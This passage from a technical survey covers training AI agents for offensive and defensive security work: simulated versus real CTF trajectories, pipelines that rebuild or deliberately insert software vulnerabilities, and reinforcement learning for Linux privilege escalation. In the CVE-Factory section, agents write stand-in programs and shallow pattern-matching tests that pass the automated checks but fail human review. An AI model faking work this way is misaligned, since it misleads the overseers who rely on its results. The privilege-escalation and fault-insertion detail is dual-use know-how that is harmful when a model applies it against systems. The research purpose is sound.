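A second experiment kept the challenges fixed and varied the number of sessions for each. Qwen3-14B solved 5.7% of NYU CTF Bench (11 tasks) with one session per writeup and 9.9% (19 tasks) with three. Additional sessions therefore help even without new challenges. They may show another route to the flag or a different recovery from a mistake. They may also dilute the terminal's false replies, because the terminal is unlikely to make the same error every time.

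### Simulated against executed trajectories

The obvious comparison is with CTF-Dojo, where the teachers attacked running machines. Both projects trained the same three Qwen3 models.

| | Cyber-Zero | CTF-Dojo |
|---|---|---|
| Training trajectories | 9,464 | 486 |
| Challenges in the source pool | 4,610 | 658, of which the teachers solved 274 |
| Teacher | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | DeepSeek-V3-0324 and Qwen3-Coder |
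| Use of writeups | The terminal has one for every challenge and can drop hints | The teacher reads one for some challenges |
| Qwen3-8B, all 323 tasks | 23.2% | 18.9% |
| Qwen3-14B, all 323 tasks | 29.1% | 25.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, all 323 tasks | 33.4% | 31.9% |

At 32B parameters, Cyber-Zero solved 108 tasks to the other's 103. It solved six more on NYU CTF Bench and one fewer on InterCode-CTF, and the two tied on Cybench.

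Even that small lead is uncertain, because the group sampled CTF-Dojo's answers but not Cyber-Zero's. Sampling can change a score by more than 1.5 points. The Cyber-Zero version of Qwen3-14B scored 9.9% on NYU CTF Bench without sampling and 7.7% when Zhuo and colleagues sampled its answers.

The ratio of nearly twenty trajectories to one also exaggerates the difference in effort between Cyber-Zero and CTF-Dojo. CTF-Dojo's teacher models made up to 7,896 attempts to produce 486 training trajectories, while Cyber-Zero needed about 18,564 simulated sessions to produce 9,464, a ratio of a little over two to one in attempts. Although each simulated session needs a second model to write the machine's side, nobody has to build the machine.

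Comparing similar amounts of data is a better test of quality, and the experiment on variety nearly allows this. Qwen3-14B scored 58.2% on InterCode-CTF after training on a tenth of Cyber-Zero's challenges, which is about 460 challenges and perhaps 950 trajectories. The same model scored 71.4% after training on CTF-Dojo's 486 trajectories with the same main training settings. This is the strongest sign in either paper that a trajectory from a real machine is worth more than a simulated one.

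This comparison still does not prove that execution made the difference. The second teacher probably does not explain the result, since the CTF-Dojo paper by Zhuo and colleagues reports that DeepSeek's trajectories alone took the 14B model to 24.8% overall, against 25.7% with both teachers. The choice of challenges is harder to rule out as an explanation. CTF-Dojo's data come only from challenges that a model solved on a real machine, so they tend to be easier, which may make them better training for a high-school benchmark. Cyber-Zero's player could get through harder challenges with help from the terminal. The two datasets also used different kinds of hints, which left different traces in the trajectories.

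Work outside security suggests that training in simulation can sometimes compete with training in real environments. *LLMs as Scalable, General-Purpose Simulators For Evolving Digital Agent Training* (2025) trained agents to use websites and phone apps on simulated screens alone. Success on AndroidWorld, a test of phone tasks, rose from 0% to 9%, and on the web benchmark WebArena the agent beat one trained on data from the test environment. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025) extends the idea to reinforcement learning, with a language model simulating the environment's responses to the agent's actions during training. The simulator in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) is a model trained to predict a terminal's exact next output, which might reduce the false outputs that a prompted model produces.

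Errors in a simulation probably matter more for hacking than for web browsing. An agent can learn where to click from a made-up shop page that gets many details wrong, but an attack on a compiled program may depend on a single byte.

The group could already compare real and simulated sessions directly, because CTF-Dojo contains 150 challenges with both a running machine and a writeup. The same teacher could attempt each challenge twice with the same hints, once on the machine and once against a simulated terminal. One student could then train on the real trajectories and another on an equal number of simulated ones. Neither paper reports such an experiment. Running the commands from the simulated sessions on the real machines would also show how many of the simulated outputs were false.

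## Training tasks built from vulnerabilities in real software

CTF challenges are designed to be solvable and to run on other people's machines, but vulnerabilities in ordinary software are accidental, so anyone training an agent on them has to build the target and devise a check for success. Three groups published ways to do this in 2026. CVE-Factory rebuilds disclosed vulnerabilities in many programming languages, CyberFactory expands an existing archive of reproducible vulnerabilities, and CyberForge inserts new vulnerabilities into working programs.

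### From a catalogue entry to a running target

A CVE entry usually contains a short description, a weakness category, the affected versions and a few links. Before an agent can practise on it, someone has to rebuild the vulnerable version of the program. For a WordPress plugin, that means setting up an old copy of the plugin with a web server and a database. A C library may need compilers and dependencies that have since changed. They also have to identify the last vulnerable version and the first fixed one, often from a vague note in the project's history. Many entries don't include an input that triggers the fault, so they have to find that too. *CVE-Factory* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an average of more than ten hours of expert work per CVE, while setting up a CTF challenge by hand takes about one hour.

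OSS-Fuzz, the Google service behind CyberGym, removes much of this work for C and C++ projects. Each enrolled project has a build script, sanitizer settings and harnesses, small programs that feed an input into one part of the code. But the service's records do not always identify the change that fixed a fault, and old versions may no longer build. *ARVO* (Mei, Del Castillo and colleagues, 2026) addresses these problems with an archive that pairs a vulnerable build with a fixed one and includes an input that tells them apart. *CyberFactory* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the archive contains more than 6,100 vulnerabilities.

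ARVO finds the fix by binary search. Suppose a known input crashes version 1 of a program but not version 1,001. The search builds version 501 and runs the input on it. If the program still crashes, the fix came later; otherwise, it came in version 501 or earlier. Each build rules out half of the remaining versions, so about ten are enough to find the fix. The method fails if too many of the versions no longer build, or if the crash comes and goes for reasons unrelated to the fix.

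This supply is likely to grow. Mei and colleagues report that OSS-Fuzz has adopted their reproduction tool. They plan to add the tool that locates fixes, to correct errors in OSS-Fuzz's records, and to extend the archive to the Linux kernel.

### The differential check

For an input x, Yang and colleagues define the check as

V(x) = 1[crash(b⁻, x)] ∧ 1[¬crash(b⁺, x)]

Here b⁻ is the build before the fix, b⁺ is the build after it, and crash(b, x) is true if running b on x triggers the sanitizer. 1[…] is 1 if the condition inside is true and 0 otherwise, so V(x) is 1 only if x crashes b⁻ but not b⁺.

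Take an invented image viewer that reads a picture's width from the file and trusts it. The fix makes the viewer reject impossible widths. An agent's input can then have four outcomes:

| Vulnerable build | Fixed build | V(x) | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes | Runs | 1 | The file states an impossible width, which the fix rejects |
| Crashes | Crashes | 0 | The file has a damaged colour table, which neither version checks |
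| Runs | Runs | 0 | The file states an odd but harmless width |
| Runs | Crashes | 0 | The fix contains a mistake, and a file that used to open now crashes the viewer |

A verdict of 1 is strong but not conclusive evidence that the agent triggered the intended fault. If the fix came with other changes, the result may depend on one of those instead. In one of CyberForge's two pipelines, Lbath and colleagues therefore also require the sanitizer to report the expected kind of error at the expected place in the code.

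An attempt with a verdict of 0 may also contain a real discovery. An input that crashes both builds may have triggered an unknown fault or shown that the fix was incomplete. Rejection sampling would discard such attempts along with the useless ones. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), a company blog post that covers CyberGym in some detail, the benchmark's creators recorded 759 crashes in patched builds. Of these, 35 still occurred in the latest version of the software, and manual review confirmed nine separate, previously unknown vulnerabilities. Wang and colleagues count 34 such vulnerabilities and 18 incomplete fixes across all their experiments.

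The verdict can also guide an agent during an attempt. Yang and colleagues describe a loop in which the agent uses the verdict and the sanitizer's report to revise its input. In Tencent's *Xuanwu Atuin AI on CyberGym* (2026), by contrast, the agents got no feedback from the fixed build. An input that crashes both builds has probably triggered the wrong fault, and only an agent with feedback from the fixed build can use that information, so CyberGym scores under these two rules are not strictly comparable.

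Repair needs a different check. The agent now changes the code instead of the input, and the verifier runs a known triggering input x* on the repaired build b′:

R(b′) = 1[b′ compiles] ∧ 1[¬crash(b′, x*)]

This is the SEC-bench rule for patches. An agent could satisfy it by removing the feature that contains the fault, so some verifiers also test the program's normal functions.

### CVE-Factory rebuilds disclosed vulnerabilities

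Luo and colleagues, most at the Harbin Institute of Technology and the Chinese technology company Kuaishou, divide the work among six agents. One gathers information about the CVE, another writes the task text, the tests and a reference fix, and a third builds the machine. The other three check that the vulnerability is present, that the fix removes it and that the whole package works. The agent that builds the machine cannot see the tests or the fix, so it cannot fake a machine to satisfy them. Scripts decide whether each stage has succeeded, and agents can return faulty files to the agent that wrote them.

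Every task has a functional test, which must pass both before and after the fix, and a vulnerability test, which must fail before the fix and pass after it. The agent that later attempts the task has to repair the software after reading a complaint in the style of an ordinary user, such as a WordPress site owner who has noticed something odd.

Dividing the work among agents made a large difference on a sample of 31 CVEs. A single Claude Code agent completed none of them, an earlier system called CVE-Genie completed 48.4%, and CVE-Factory completed 90.3%. When Luo and colleagues merged the last three stages into one, the rate fell to 58.1%, because a single agent had to sort out faults in the machine, the tests and the fix at once.

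To measure quality, Luo and colleagues used CVE-Factory to rebuild 215 tasks that security experts had prepared for PatchEval, a repair benchmark. CVE-Factory's fixes passed the experts' tests on the experts' machines in 95.35% of cases. The experts' fixes passed CVE-Factory's tests on its own machines in 96.13% of cases, excluding cases where CVE-Factory's tests were stricter.

That exclusion matters because only 54.88% of CVE-Factory's tests behaved as expected when Luo and colleagues ran them on the experts' unrepaired machines. They attribute the rest to stricter security standards (16.03%) and to tests that need a complete running system (29.09%). Some of these tests were plainly better than the originals. In one task, CVE-Factory's tests caught that the experts' fix had repaired the Unix half of a JavaScript library but left the Windows half vulnerable. But an agent that compared the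 two sets of tests rated about a quarter of CVE-Factory's as worse.

### Tasks that pass the scripts but fail review

PatchEval covers three languages and well-documented projects. For a harder test, Luo and colleagues selected 554 CVEs published between May and December 2025, excluding those that needed special hardware or proprietary software. CVE-Factory reported success on 499. Human reviewers then checked each of these and rejected 187, leaving 312, or 56.3% of the 554.

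The paper's abstract gives the success rate as 66.2%, or 312 of 471 CVEs, because Luo and colleagues exclude cases they consider objectively impossible to reproduce. They removed 42 CVEs whose software was unavailable, 6 that failed because of outside problems such as network timeouts, and 35 that failed because of the team's own scripts for reading test results. The last group hardly counts as impossible to reproduce, so 56.3% is a better guide to the share of CVEs the pipeline turns into usable tasks in a batch of this kind.

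In 94 of the 187 rejected tasks, the agents had written a stand-in program instead of installing the real software. Another 51 had tests that searched the source code for a pattern without running an attack, and 24 had machines that already had the fix. The remaining 18 had defective fixes or tests, or bypassed part of the system.

All 187 had passed the scripts. A vulnerability test that fails before the fix and passes after it shows that the test and the fix are consistent with each other, but a twenty-line stand-in for the real program can produce the same result. Luo and colleagues traced most of the stand-ins and pattern searches to early decisions. The agent gathering information would judge a project too complex and pick one file from it, and the later agents accepted its reasoning. Sometimes even the agent responsible for rejecting stand-ins did so. An improved judge, instructed to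 ignore such reasoning, agreed with the human reviewers on all 500 CVEs compared.

The same pipeline produced the training set, using 770 CVEs from PatchEval's training data and 300 more from the public catalogue. Luo and colleagues describe no manual review of these tasks. If a similar share were imitations, the student would still have practised finding and repairing faults, but often in far smaller programs than the task implied.

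### Qwen3-32B learns to repair

Luo and colleagues used SFT to train Qwen3-32B on trajectories generated by Claude Opus 4.5, first on about 3,000 from the PatchEval tasks and then on about 4,000 that included the additional CVEs. They tested it on PatchEval, on Terminal-Bench, which covers general command-line work, and on LiveCVEBench, a set of 190 repair tasks in 14 languages that they built from the reviewed CVEs. For comparison, they trained the same model on 4,000 trajectories from SETA, a collection of 400 general terminal tasks. All scores are percentages.

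| Model | LiveCVEBench | PatchEval | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 5.29 | 5.66 | 12.50 |
| with 4,000 SETA trajectories | 21.69 | 14.62 | 27.50 |
| with 3,000 CVE-Factory trajectories | 31.05 | 19.81 | 31.25 |
| with 4,000 CVE-Factory trajectories | 35.79 | 23.58 | 28.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34.39 | 28.77 | 45.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (teacher) | 41.27 | 32.08 | 48.75 |

On LiveCVEBench the student went from 10 solved tasks to 68, a gain of 30.5 points. Training on the general terminal tasks, which don't focus on vulnerabilities, produced 16.4 of those points. Much of the untrained model's weakness was therefore in working through long tasks at a command line. The other 14 points are better evidence that security tasks are valuable, although CVE-Factory also had more than twice as many different tasks as SETA, and that variety may have helped.

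The student's lead over Claude Sonnet 4.5 on LiveCVEBench is three tasks, and Sonnet reached 38.10% with a different scaffold. The gains spread beyond the languages in the training data. The 3,000 trajectories covered only Python, JavaScript and Go, but the student went from solving no C tasks to six.

### CyberFactory and a written procedure for the teacher

CyberFactory trains a model to trigger faults. Its tasks come from ARVO, OSS-Fuzz and other CVEs, in rising order of difficulty. ARVO supplies builds and a working trigger. For OSS-Fuzz records without a known fix, Yang and colleagues use ARVO's binary search to find it. For other CVEs, they use the affected version numbers to find the change that fixed the fault, then build the program as it was before and after that change.

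They then have models attempt these tasks with extra information, such as the type of weakness, and discard those the models solve right away. The filter keeps every task that no model solves, so broken tasks remain and waste the teacher's attempts, as in CTF-Dojo.

The teacher, GLM-5.2, is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Without guidance, it often guessed at inputs and used up its time on repeated tries. Yang and colleagues gave it a written procedure for analysing a vulnerability: inspect the program and how it builds, explore possible inputs with suitable testing tools, confirm the evidence, and revise the approach if confirmation fails. With the procedure, GLM-5.2 solved 46.5% of CyberGym tasks in 15-minute attempts, compared with 43.3% in one-hour attempts without it. If every attempt used its full time, the procedure would yield about four times as many successful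 trajectories per hour.

The procedure is the same for every task, whereas each writeup in CTF-Dojo gave the solution to a single challenge. The student can learn to follow the procedure from the code it is given. When Yang and colleagues removed the procedure at test time, the student still used much of it. However, they did not train a second student on unguided trajectories, so the procedure's contribution to the final score is unknown.

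The student, OpenAegis, started as Qwen 3.5, a model with 397 billion parameters. Fine-tuning raised its CyberGym score from 29.6% to 58.1%, with one hour per task. On the same scaffold, GLM-5.2 scored 43.3% and Kimi K2.7, another large open-weight model, scored 51.7%.

### How much of the gain came from training

An agent working on a large program can fill its context, the text a model can take in at once, before it finds a trigger. OpenAegis handles this with compaction, in which the agent replaces its record with a summary of confirmed findings, failed attempts, open ideas and remaining steps when the context is nearly full, and then continues.

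OpenAegis scored 58.1% with compaction, 52.1% when it kept its full history, and 45.6% when it dropped old text. Compaction reduced the share of attempts that ran out of context from 18.7% to 7.0%. The 58.1% is from the best of three settings for when to compact, whose scores ranged from 54.5% to 58.1%.

Whether these six points inflate the gain depends on how the baselines were run. Yang and colleagues state that every model had the same scaffold, tools, prompt and time, and that they used compaction both to collect trajectories and at test time. They do not state that the baselines had it. If compaction was part of the shared scaffold, the comparison is fair. If it was not, the full-history score is the better one to compare:

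| Baselines' context handling | OpenAegis score to compare | Gain over Qwen 3.5 | Lead over Kimi K2.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same compaction | 58.1% | 28.5 points | 6.4 points |
| Full history | 52.1% | 22.5 points | 0.4 points |

Most of OpenAegis's gain over Qwen 3.5 remains with or without compaction, but its lead over Kimi K2.7 nearly disappears without compaction. The full-history score may also understate the effect of training, because OpenAegis was trained on compacted trajectories and might have performed better with full histories if it had been trained on them.

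Overlap between training and test tasks could matter more than compaction. In the ready-made version of CyberGym for Inspect, the UK government's evaluation software, some of the tasks from Wang and colleagues have ARVO numbers in their names, and CyberFactory uses ARVO for training. Yang and colleagues do not describe removing CyberGym's 1,507 tasks from the training data, and they do not give the number of trajectories. Even without identical tasks, the two sets could share projects, harnesses and file formats. Yang and colleagues have released the training tasks, so others could compare them with CyberGym's and score OpenAegis separately on CyberGym projects that do not appear in its training data.

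The baselines also depend heavily on the test conditions. GLM-5.2 scored 43.3% in the CyberFactory comparison, but Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, lists it at 77.2% and describes runs in Claude Code with no time limit. Tencent reached 84.8% (1,278 of the 1,507 tasks) by using the same model in a system of several cooperating agents. A model that scores 58.1% in an hour has beaten GLM-5.2 under that time limit, but this doesn't establish that it is better at finding triggers in general. The best baseline for isolating the effect of training is still Qwen 3.5, the same model before fine-tuning.

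### CyberForge inserts new faults

Both CVE-Factory and CyberFactory depend on vulnerabilities that have already been disclosed. Lbath and colleagues, at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and two universities, instead deliberately damage working software. They started with 100 C and C++ projects from OSS-Fuzz whose own tests all passed five times in a row.

One of the faults CyberForge inserted is in Guetzli, Google's program for compressing JPEG images. Each segment of a JPEG file includes its own length, and Guetzli checks that this length fits within the file. CyberForge deleted the line with that check. A file with a segment length that is too large now makes the program read memory beyond the end of the file, the same kind of error as the 2014 Heartbleed vulnerability. Normal images have correct segment lengths, so Guetzli's tests still pass.

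For training, an inserted fault has an advantage over a historical one because the clean and damaged builds differ only in the inserted change. An input that crashes only the damaged build must therefore depend on that change, whereas a historical fix may have arrived with other edits.

CyberForge uses two pipelines to choose where to insert faults. The fuzzer-guided pipeline picks code that an existing OSS-Fuzz harness can reach, weakens a safety check there, and searches for a trigger using a model and brief random testing. The agent-led pipeline searches more widely, either finding code that resembles past vulnerabilities or having specialist agents propose weak points, and then traces how outside input could reach them. The fuzzer-guided pipeline produced 643 of the accepted faults in 15 weakness categories, and the agent-led pipeline produced 391 in 62.

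### Why most injections failed

Lbath and colleagues made 16,172 attempts, of which 1,034 (6.4%) passed validation. To pass, a fault must go undetected by the project's tests but have an input that triggers it.

Hiding a fault from the tests is easier than making one that can be triggered. In an experiment with the agent-led pipeline, a simple agent working in one pass produced code that compiled and passed the tests in 68.2% of attempts, but none of those faults could be triggered. Adding input tracing and repeated attempts raised the share that compiled and passed the tests only to 77.6%, but it raised the share that passed full validation from zero to 7.5%. With tracing alone, 2.8% passed full validation, and with repeated attempts alone, 3.5% did.

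The most common cause of failure in both pipelines was a proposed trigger that did nothing, which accounted for 44.6% of failures in the fuzzer-guided pipeline and 33.1% in the agent-led one. The agent's change may have created no fault, because large programs often check the same value more than once. If an agent removes one length check but an earlier function already rejects bad lengths, the program is as safe as before. In other cases, the fault may be real, and the agent may have failed to find the input that reaches it. The verifier cannot distinguish between these cases, and CyberForge discards both.

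This selection favours faults that are easy to trigger. The agents ran on Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google DeepMind, so a fault was kept only if that model or the random testing could trigger it. Random testing triggered 421 of the 1,034 faults. Four kinds of error make up 57% of the collection: out-of-bounds reads, off-by-one errors, null pointer dereferences and copies made without checking the size.

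Lbath and colleagues argue that their faults resemble real ones, and they compare the two groups using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance:

D = max |F(k) − G(k)|

Here F(k) is the share of inserted faults that involve changes to at most k functions, G(k) is the same share for real vulnerabilities, and D is the largest gap between the two over all values of k. D is 0.165, compared with 0.190 between two collections of real vulnerabilities, so by this measure the inserted faults differ from real vulnerabilities no more than the two real collections differ from each other. The other published comparisons are less favourable. For the number of files changed, the gap is 0.123, compared with 0.065 between the real collections, and for the number of separate edits it is 0.243, compared with 0.205. All but nine of the inserted faults changed a single file. These measures also don't capture how hard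 a fault is to notice, which can vary widely even among small edits.

Electricity for generating the whole collection, including failed attempts, cost $253, or about 25 cents per accepted fault. Teacher trajectories brought the total to $1,032. Generation is cheap enough to make more faults even with a 6.4% success rate.

### What the CyberForge students gained

The teachers then tried to repair the damaged programs. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini produced 1,194 successful trajectories, and Gemma 4 31B 880. Lbath and colleagues used SFT to train three sizes of Gemma 4 on each set and tested them on 150 repair tasks from SEC-bench. The table gives the percentage repaired.

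| Student | Before training | Gemma 4 31B as teacher | GPT-5.4-mini as teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B (smallest) | 6.0 | 10.7 | 9.3 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 8.7 | 16.0 | 16.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 58.0 | 64.7 | 72.7 |

With GPT-5.4-mini as its teacher, the 31B student went from repairing 87 programs to 109, compared with 111 for the teacher. The student, an open-weight model, also improved by 6.7 points without a stronger model at any stage, when it inserted the faults itself and learned from its own successful repairs.

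Part of the SEC-bench gain may reflect familiarity with the test, because Lbath and colleagues rewrote commands, file locations and outputs in the training trajectories to match those in SEC-bench. The 12B model's gain came entirely from testing its own changes more often, so it probably learned a working method more than new knowledge of vulnerabilities. After training on 220 trajectories from the Gemma teacher, the 12B model scored 3.6%, below its starting score of 8.7%. It scored 12.1% with 440 trajectories and 16.0% with all 880.

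PatchEval is a better test of whether the skill carries over, because its 230 vulnerabilities are in Go, JavaScript and Python, while CyberForge contains only C and C++. With GPT-5.4-mini as its teacher, the 31B student improved from 12.2% to 14.8%, or six more repairs. The 12B student improved from 3.9% to 12.8%.

### Triggering a fault and repairing one

Of the three projects, only CyberFactory measured a gain in triggering faults. It also produced training tasks for repair, but Yang and colleagues leave a rigorous test of that skill to future work. CVE-Factory and CyberForge report gains only in repair, although every CyberForge fault comes with a trigger that could support training agents to trigger faults.

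Repairing a vulnerability and triggering it both require an agent to find the relevant code and understand what is wrong with it, so practice at one may help with the other. An agent repairing a SEC-bench program can run the known trigger after each change to see whether the crash has gone, but an agent looking for a trigger has to work backwards from the fault to find an input that passes every check on the way to it. On SEC-bench, the best success rate in 2025 was nearly twice as high for repair as for triggering.

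None of the three papers tests whether training on repair makes a model better at triggering faults. SEC-bench contains both tasks, so Lbath and colleagues could test this with their existing student models. CyberGym-E2E, from Shi and colleagues, would allow a broader test because it includes vulnerabilities from 139 projects.

Repair scores also depend on how strict the verifier is. PatchEval can count a patch as successful if it blocks the known trigger, or it can apply a stricter standard. The CyberForge 31B student taught by GPT-5.4-mini scored 16.5% under the looser standard and 14.8% under the stricter one, so about one in ten of the patches that blocked the known trigger failed the stricter standard.

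## Reinforcement learning with automatic checks

The student models described so far learned by SFT on finished trajectories. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model learns from its own attempts, with the verifier's result as the reward. University groups have tried RLVR on small models and narrow tasks, and at least one large developer now uses it to train its main models.

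### What imitation leaves out

*Graph Is the Verifier* (2026), a paper on training a model to detect vulnerabilities in source code, argues that copying a teacher's trajectories does not reward the student model for investigating more efficiently or finding what the teacher missed.

A student also makes mistakes that its teacher never made. In the toy challenge with the shifted letters, suppose every recorded teacher finds the shift of three at once. A student that miscounts and turns the file into gibberish has no example of what to do next. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (Normann, Happe and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason to add RLVR after SFT. With RLVR, the model practises in the situations its own choices lead to, including dead ends.

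The method works only if the model sometimes succeeds, because a model that always fails gives training no successes to reinforce. Normann and colleagues therefore start with SFT and continue until the model solves a fair share of the tasks by itself.

### Comparing attempts within a group

The projects in this section use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. The model makes G attempts at the same task, and each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average:

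Aᵢ = Rᵢ − (R₁ + … + R_G) / G

Training makes the choices in an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Some older methods train a second model to estimate how well an attempt should go. *Minerva* (2026), a paper on training models for threat intelligence, explains that GRPO doesn't need a second model because it bases this estimate on the other attempts at the same task.

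Suppose an agent makes eight attempts and succeeds in three, with a reward of +1 for success and −1 for failure. The average is (3 − 5)/8 = −0.25, so each success has an advantage of 1 − (−0.25) = 1.25 and each failure has −1 − (−0.25) = −0.75. The size of the advantages depends on how rare success was:

| Successes out of 8 | Average reward | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
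| 0 | −1 | – | 0 |
| 1 | −0.75 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| 3 | −0.25 | 1.25 | −0.75 |
| 7 | 0.75 | 0.25 | −1.75 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | – |

Many versions also divide by the group's standard deviation, which in the case of three successes gives about 1.29 and −0.77.

The first and last rows show why the model's starting level matters. If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. A model with a 1% chance of success per attempt gets at least one success in only 8% of its groups, while a model with a 20% chance gets at least one in 83%.

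GRPO usually limits how far one batch of attempts can change the model. Training maximizes

min(ρAᵢ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ)

where ρ is the probability that the updated model gives to an output, divided by the probability it had when the model produced it, and clip holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2 and the advantage is 1.25, the expression stops growing at 1.5, when the output has become 20% more likely.

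Training normally assigns an attempt's advantage to every token the agent wrote in it, so a pointless command in a successful attempt becomes more likely along with the useful ones. This effect cancels out only over many groups, and only if the pointless command appears in failures as often as in successes.

### Ten ways to misconfigure a Linux machine

Normann and colleagues at TU Wien trained PrivEsc-LLM on one narrow task, privilege escalation. The agent starts with an ordinary account on a Linux machine and has to become root, the account with full control. Intruders face this task after they first get into a machine. Each run has a new random secret, much like CTF-Dojo's per-run flags. The secret is in a file that only root can read, and the verifier checks whether the agent has obtained it.

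The hosts come from ten generators. Each plants one kind of weakness and varies the details, such as user names, passwords and file locations.

| Kind of weakness | Generator families |
|---|---|
| Too much privilege | A program always runs with root's rights; the user may run one program as root without a password; a program holds a special system permission that the user can abuse |
| Exposed or weak credentials | A password in the command history; a password in a file; a root password identical to the user's; a common root password; a login key that also works for root |
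| Unsafe scheduled jobs | A backup job that mishandles file names; a script that root runs regularly and the user can edit |

Each host also comes with a reference solution, which a script uses to check that the weakness works. CTF-Dojo has no such check.

Normann and colleagues used separate pools of values for the training hosts and an internal test set, so that the test would not repeat details from training. For example, in the family where a program always runs with root's rights, the training hosts use 24 programs and the internal test hosts use three others. The final test was an existing benchmark of 12 hosts. The researchers excluded its programs, passwords and file paths from the generators, scanned every SFT trajectory for them and found none. They based all their design choices on results from the internal test set.

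Ten of the 12 benchmark hosts have a weakness from one of the trained families, with details the model has not seen. Another lets the user run anything as root without a password. No generator produces this weakness, but it takes little skill to exploit. The last host has a weakness from a family that the researchers deliberately withheld. Its user can control Docker, the container software, and has to break out of a container to take over the machine.

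### Teachers that see the solution

For the SFT stage, the teacher was DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model. Normann and colleagues collected one set of trajectories with the reference solution in the teacher's prompt (guided) and one without it (unguided). They removed the solution before training, as Zhuo and colleagues did with the writeups in CTF-Dojo. They also varied how much of the teacher's reasoning they kept. Six students each trained on 2,000 trajectories and made 500 attempts on the internal test set, with these success rates:

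| Reasoning kept | Guided teacher | Unguided teacher |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.4% | 56.4% |
| Shortened | 60.2% | 58.2% |
| Full | 65.2% | 73.2% |

The CTF-Dojo experiments left open whether a student learns as well from hinted trajectories as from unhinted ones. Here the best student learned from the unguided teacher and led by eight points. Normann and colleagues suggest that open-ended exploration and recovery from mistakes helped this student. Even with all reasoning removed, the unguided trajectories were more than twice as long as the guided ones.

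However, the teacher ran with its thinking mode on when unguided and off when guided, so the eight-point gap combines the effect of seeing the solution with the effect of reasoning less. Full reasoning added about 400 tokens to the average guided trajectory and over 1,400 to the average unguided one. The row without reasoning partly avoids this problem. There, the unguided teacher led by five points, which could be chance with 500 attempts on each side. With shortened reasoning, the guided teacher was slightly ahead. The experiment supports the unguided recipe as a whole better than it supports the claim that seeing the solution does harm.

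### A bonus for speed

The basic reward in the second stage was +1 for reaching root and −1 for failing. Normann and colleagues also tried two bonuses, which only successful attempts could earn. One was for using few rounds, where a round is one response from the model together with the commands it triggers:

round bonus = 1 − H/20

H is the round in which the agent reached root, and 20 is the round limit. Success in round 5 earned 1.75 in total, and success in round 15 earned 1.25. The other bonus, worth at most 0.1, depended on how long the model and its commands took. A penalty of 0.05 for malformed commands to the scaffold applied throughout. Under all four rewards, the worst success scored above the best failure.

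After SFT, the model succeeded in 76% of its attempts on the internal test set. The next table shows results for each reward at the best checkpoint and at the end of training, with 100 attempts each.

| Reward | Best checkpoint, within 5 rounds | Best checkpoint, within 20 rounds | End of training, within 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 50% | 88% | 83% |
| With round bonus | 80% | 90% | 75% |
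| With time bonus | 67% | 90% | 87% |
| With both | 63% | 87% | 79% |

The success-only reward produced most of the gain. All four scores later fell while success on the training hosts stayed high, a sign that the model was overfitting to those hosts. The fall was steepest with the round bonus alone. Agents trained with that bonus often tried familiar exploits in their first round, before looking at the machine. These guesses work only if the host runs one of the 24 programs used in training.

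Under GRPO, the round bonus may come to dominate training. When all eight attempts in a group succeed, the basic reward cancels out but the round bonus does not. If four attempts succeed in round 5 and four in round 15, the average reward is 1.5, and the slower attempts get an advantage of −0.25 even though they succeeded. As the model masters its training hosts, a growing share of its updates therefore depends only on speed.

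Normann and colleagues recommend a time bonus over a round bonus, but their round bonus was also ten times as large, and they did not test other sizes. A round bonus worth at most 0.1 might have been harmless. The eight-point drop at the end of training could also be due to chance with 100 attempts, though it appears both with and without the time bonus.

### From 40.8% to 93.3%

The final model was trained with the time bonus and taken from a checkpoint well before the end of training. Each model had ten runs on each of the 12 benchmark hosts, with a limit of 20 rounds per run. The original model reached root in 49 of 120 runs (40.8%), the model after SFT in 95 (79.2%), and the model after RLVR in 112 (93.3%).

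RLVR added 17 successful runs, 11 of them on two hosts. On the host with a common root password, the SFT model tested too few passwords before its rounds ran out, and on the host with the faulty backup job, it often failed to finish in time. Training with a verifier fixed both problems. Normann and colleagues found that larger models outperformed the student at 20 rounds: the teacher succeeded in 119 runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in all 120. Within five rounds, the student succeeded in 78.3% of runs and Claude in 66.7%.

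All eight remaining failures were on the Docker host, which the trained model solved in 2 of 10 runs. It identified its access to Docker every time and usually became root inside a container, but then repeated the same steps without taking over the host itself. Gemma 4 31B, a larger open-weight model without this training, solved the host in all 10 runs. Normann and colleagues suspect that their small model lacked the necessary knowledge of Docker, because reinforcement learning mostly strengthens behaviour that a model already has.

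A single host provides little evidence about unfamiliar weaknesses in general. The 120 runs measure reliability on these 12 hosts well, but they include only 12 different tests because each host was repeated ten times.

### Generated puzzles and partial credit

Two groups published experiments applying RLVR to interactive security tasks in 2025, before Normann and colleagues, who write that they know of no earlier work of this kind.

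Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács (2025), in *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges*, wrote Random-Crypto, a program that generates 50 types of cryptography puzzle. The program picks a type, draws random keys and encrypts a random flag, and a language model writes a two-line story around the result. The easiest types include the letter shift from the toy challenge, and the hardest involve flaws in modern encryption schemes. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B, equipped with a tool for running Python code, on 5,000 generated puzzles, and checked another 50 by hand to use for testing.

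The reward gave 1.0 for the right flag, 0.5 for code that ran without error, 0.2 for a correctly written tool call and 0.1 for a correctly formatted answer. An attempt could therefore earn 0.8 without finding the flag.

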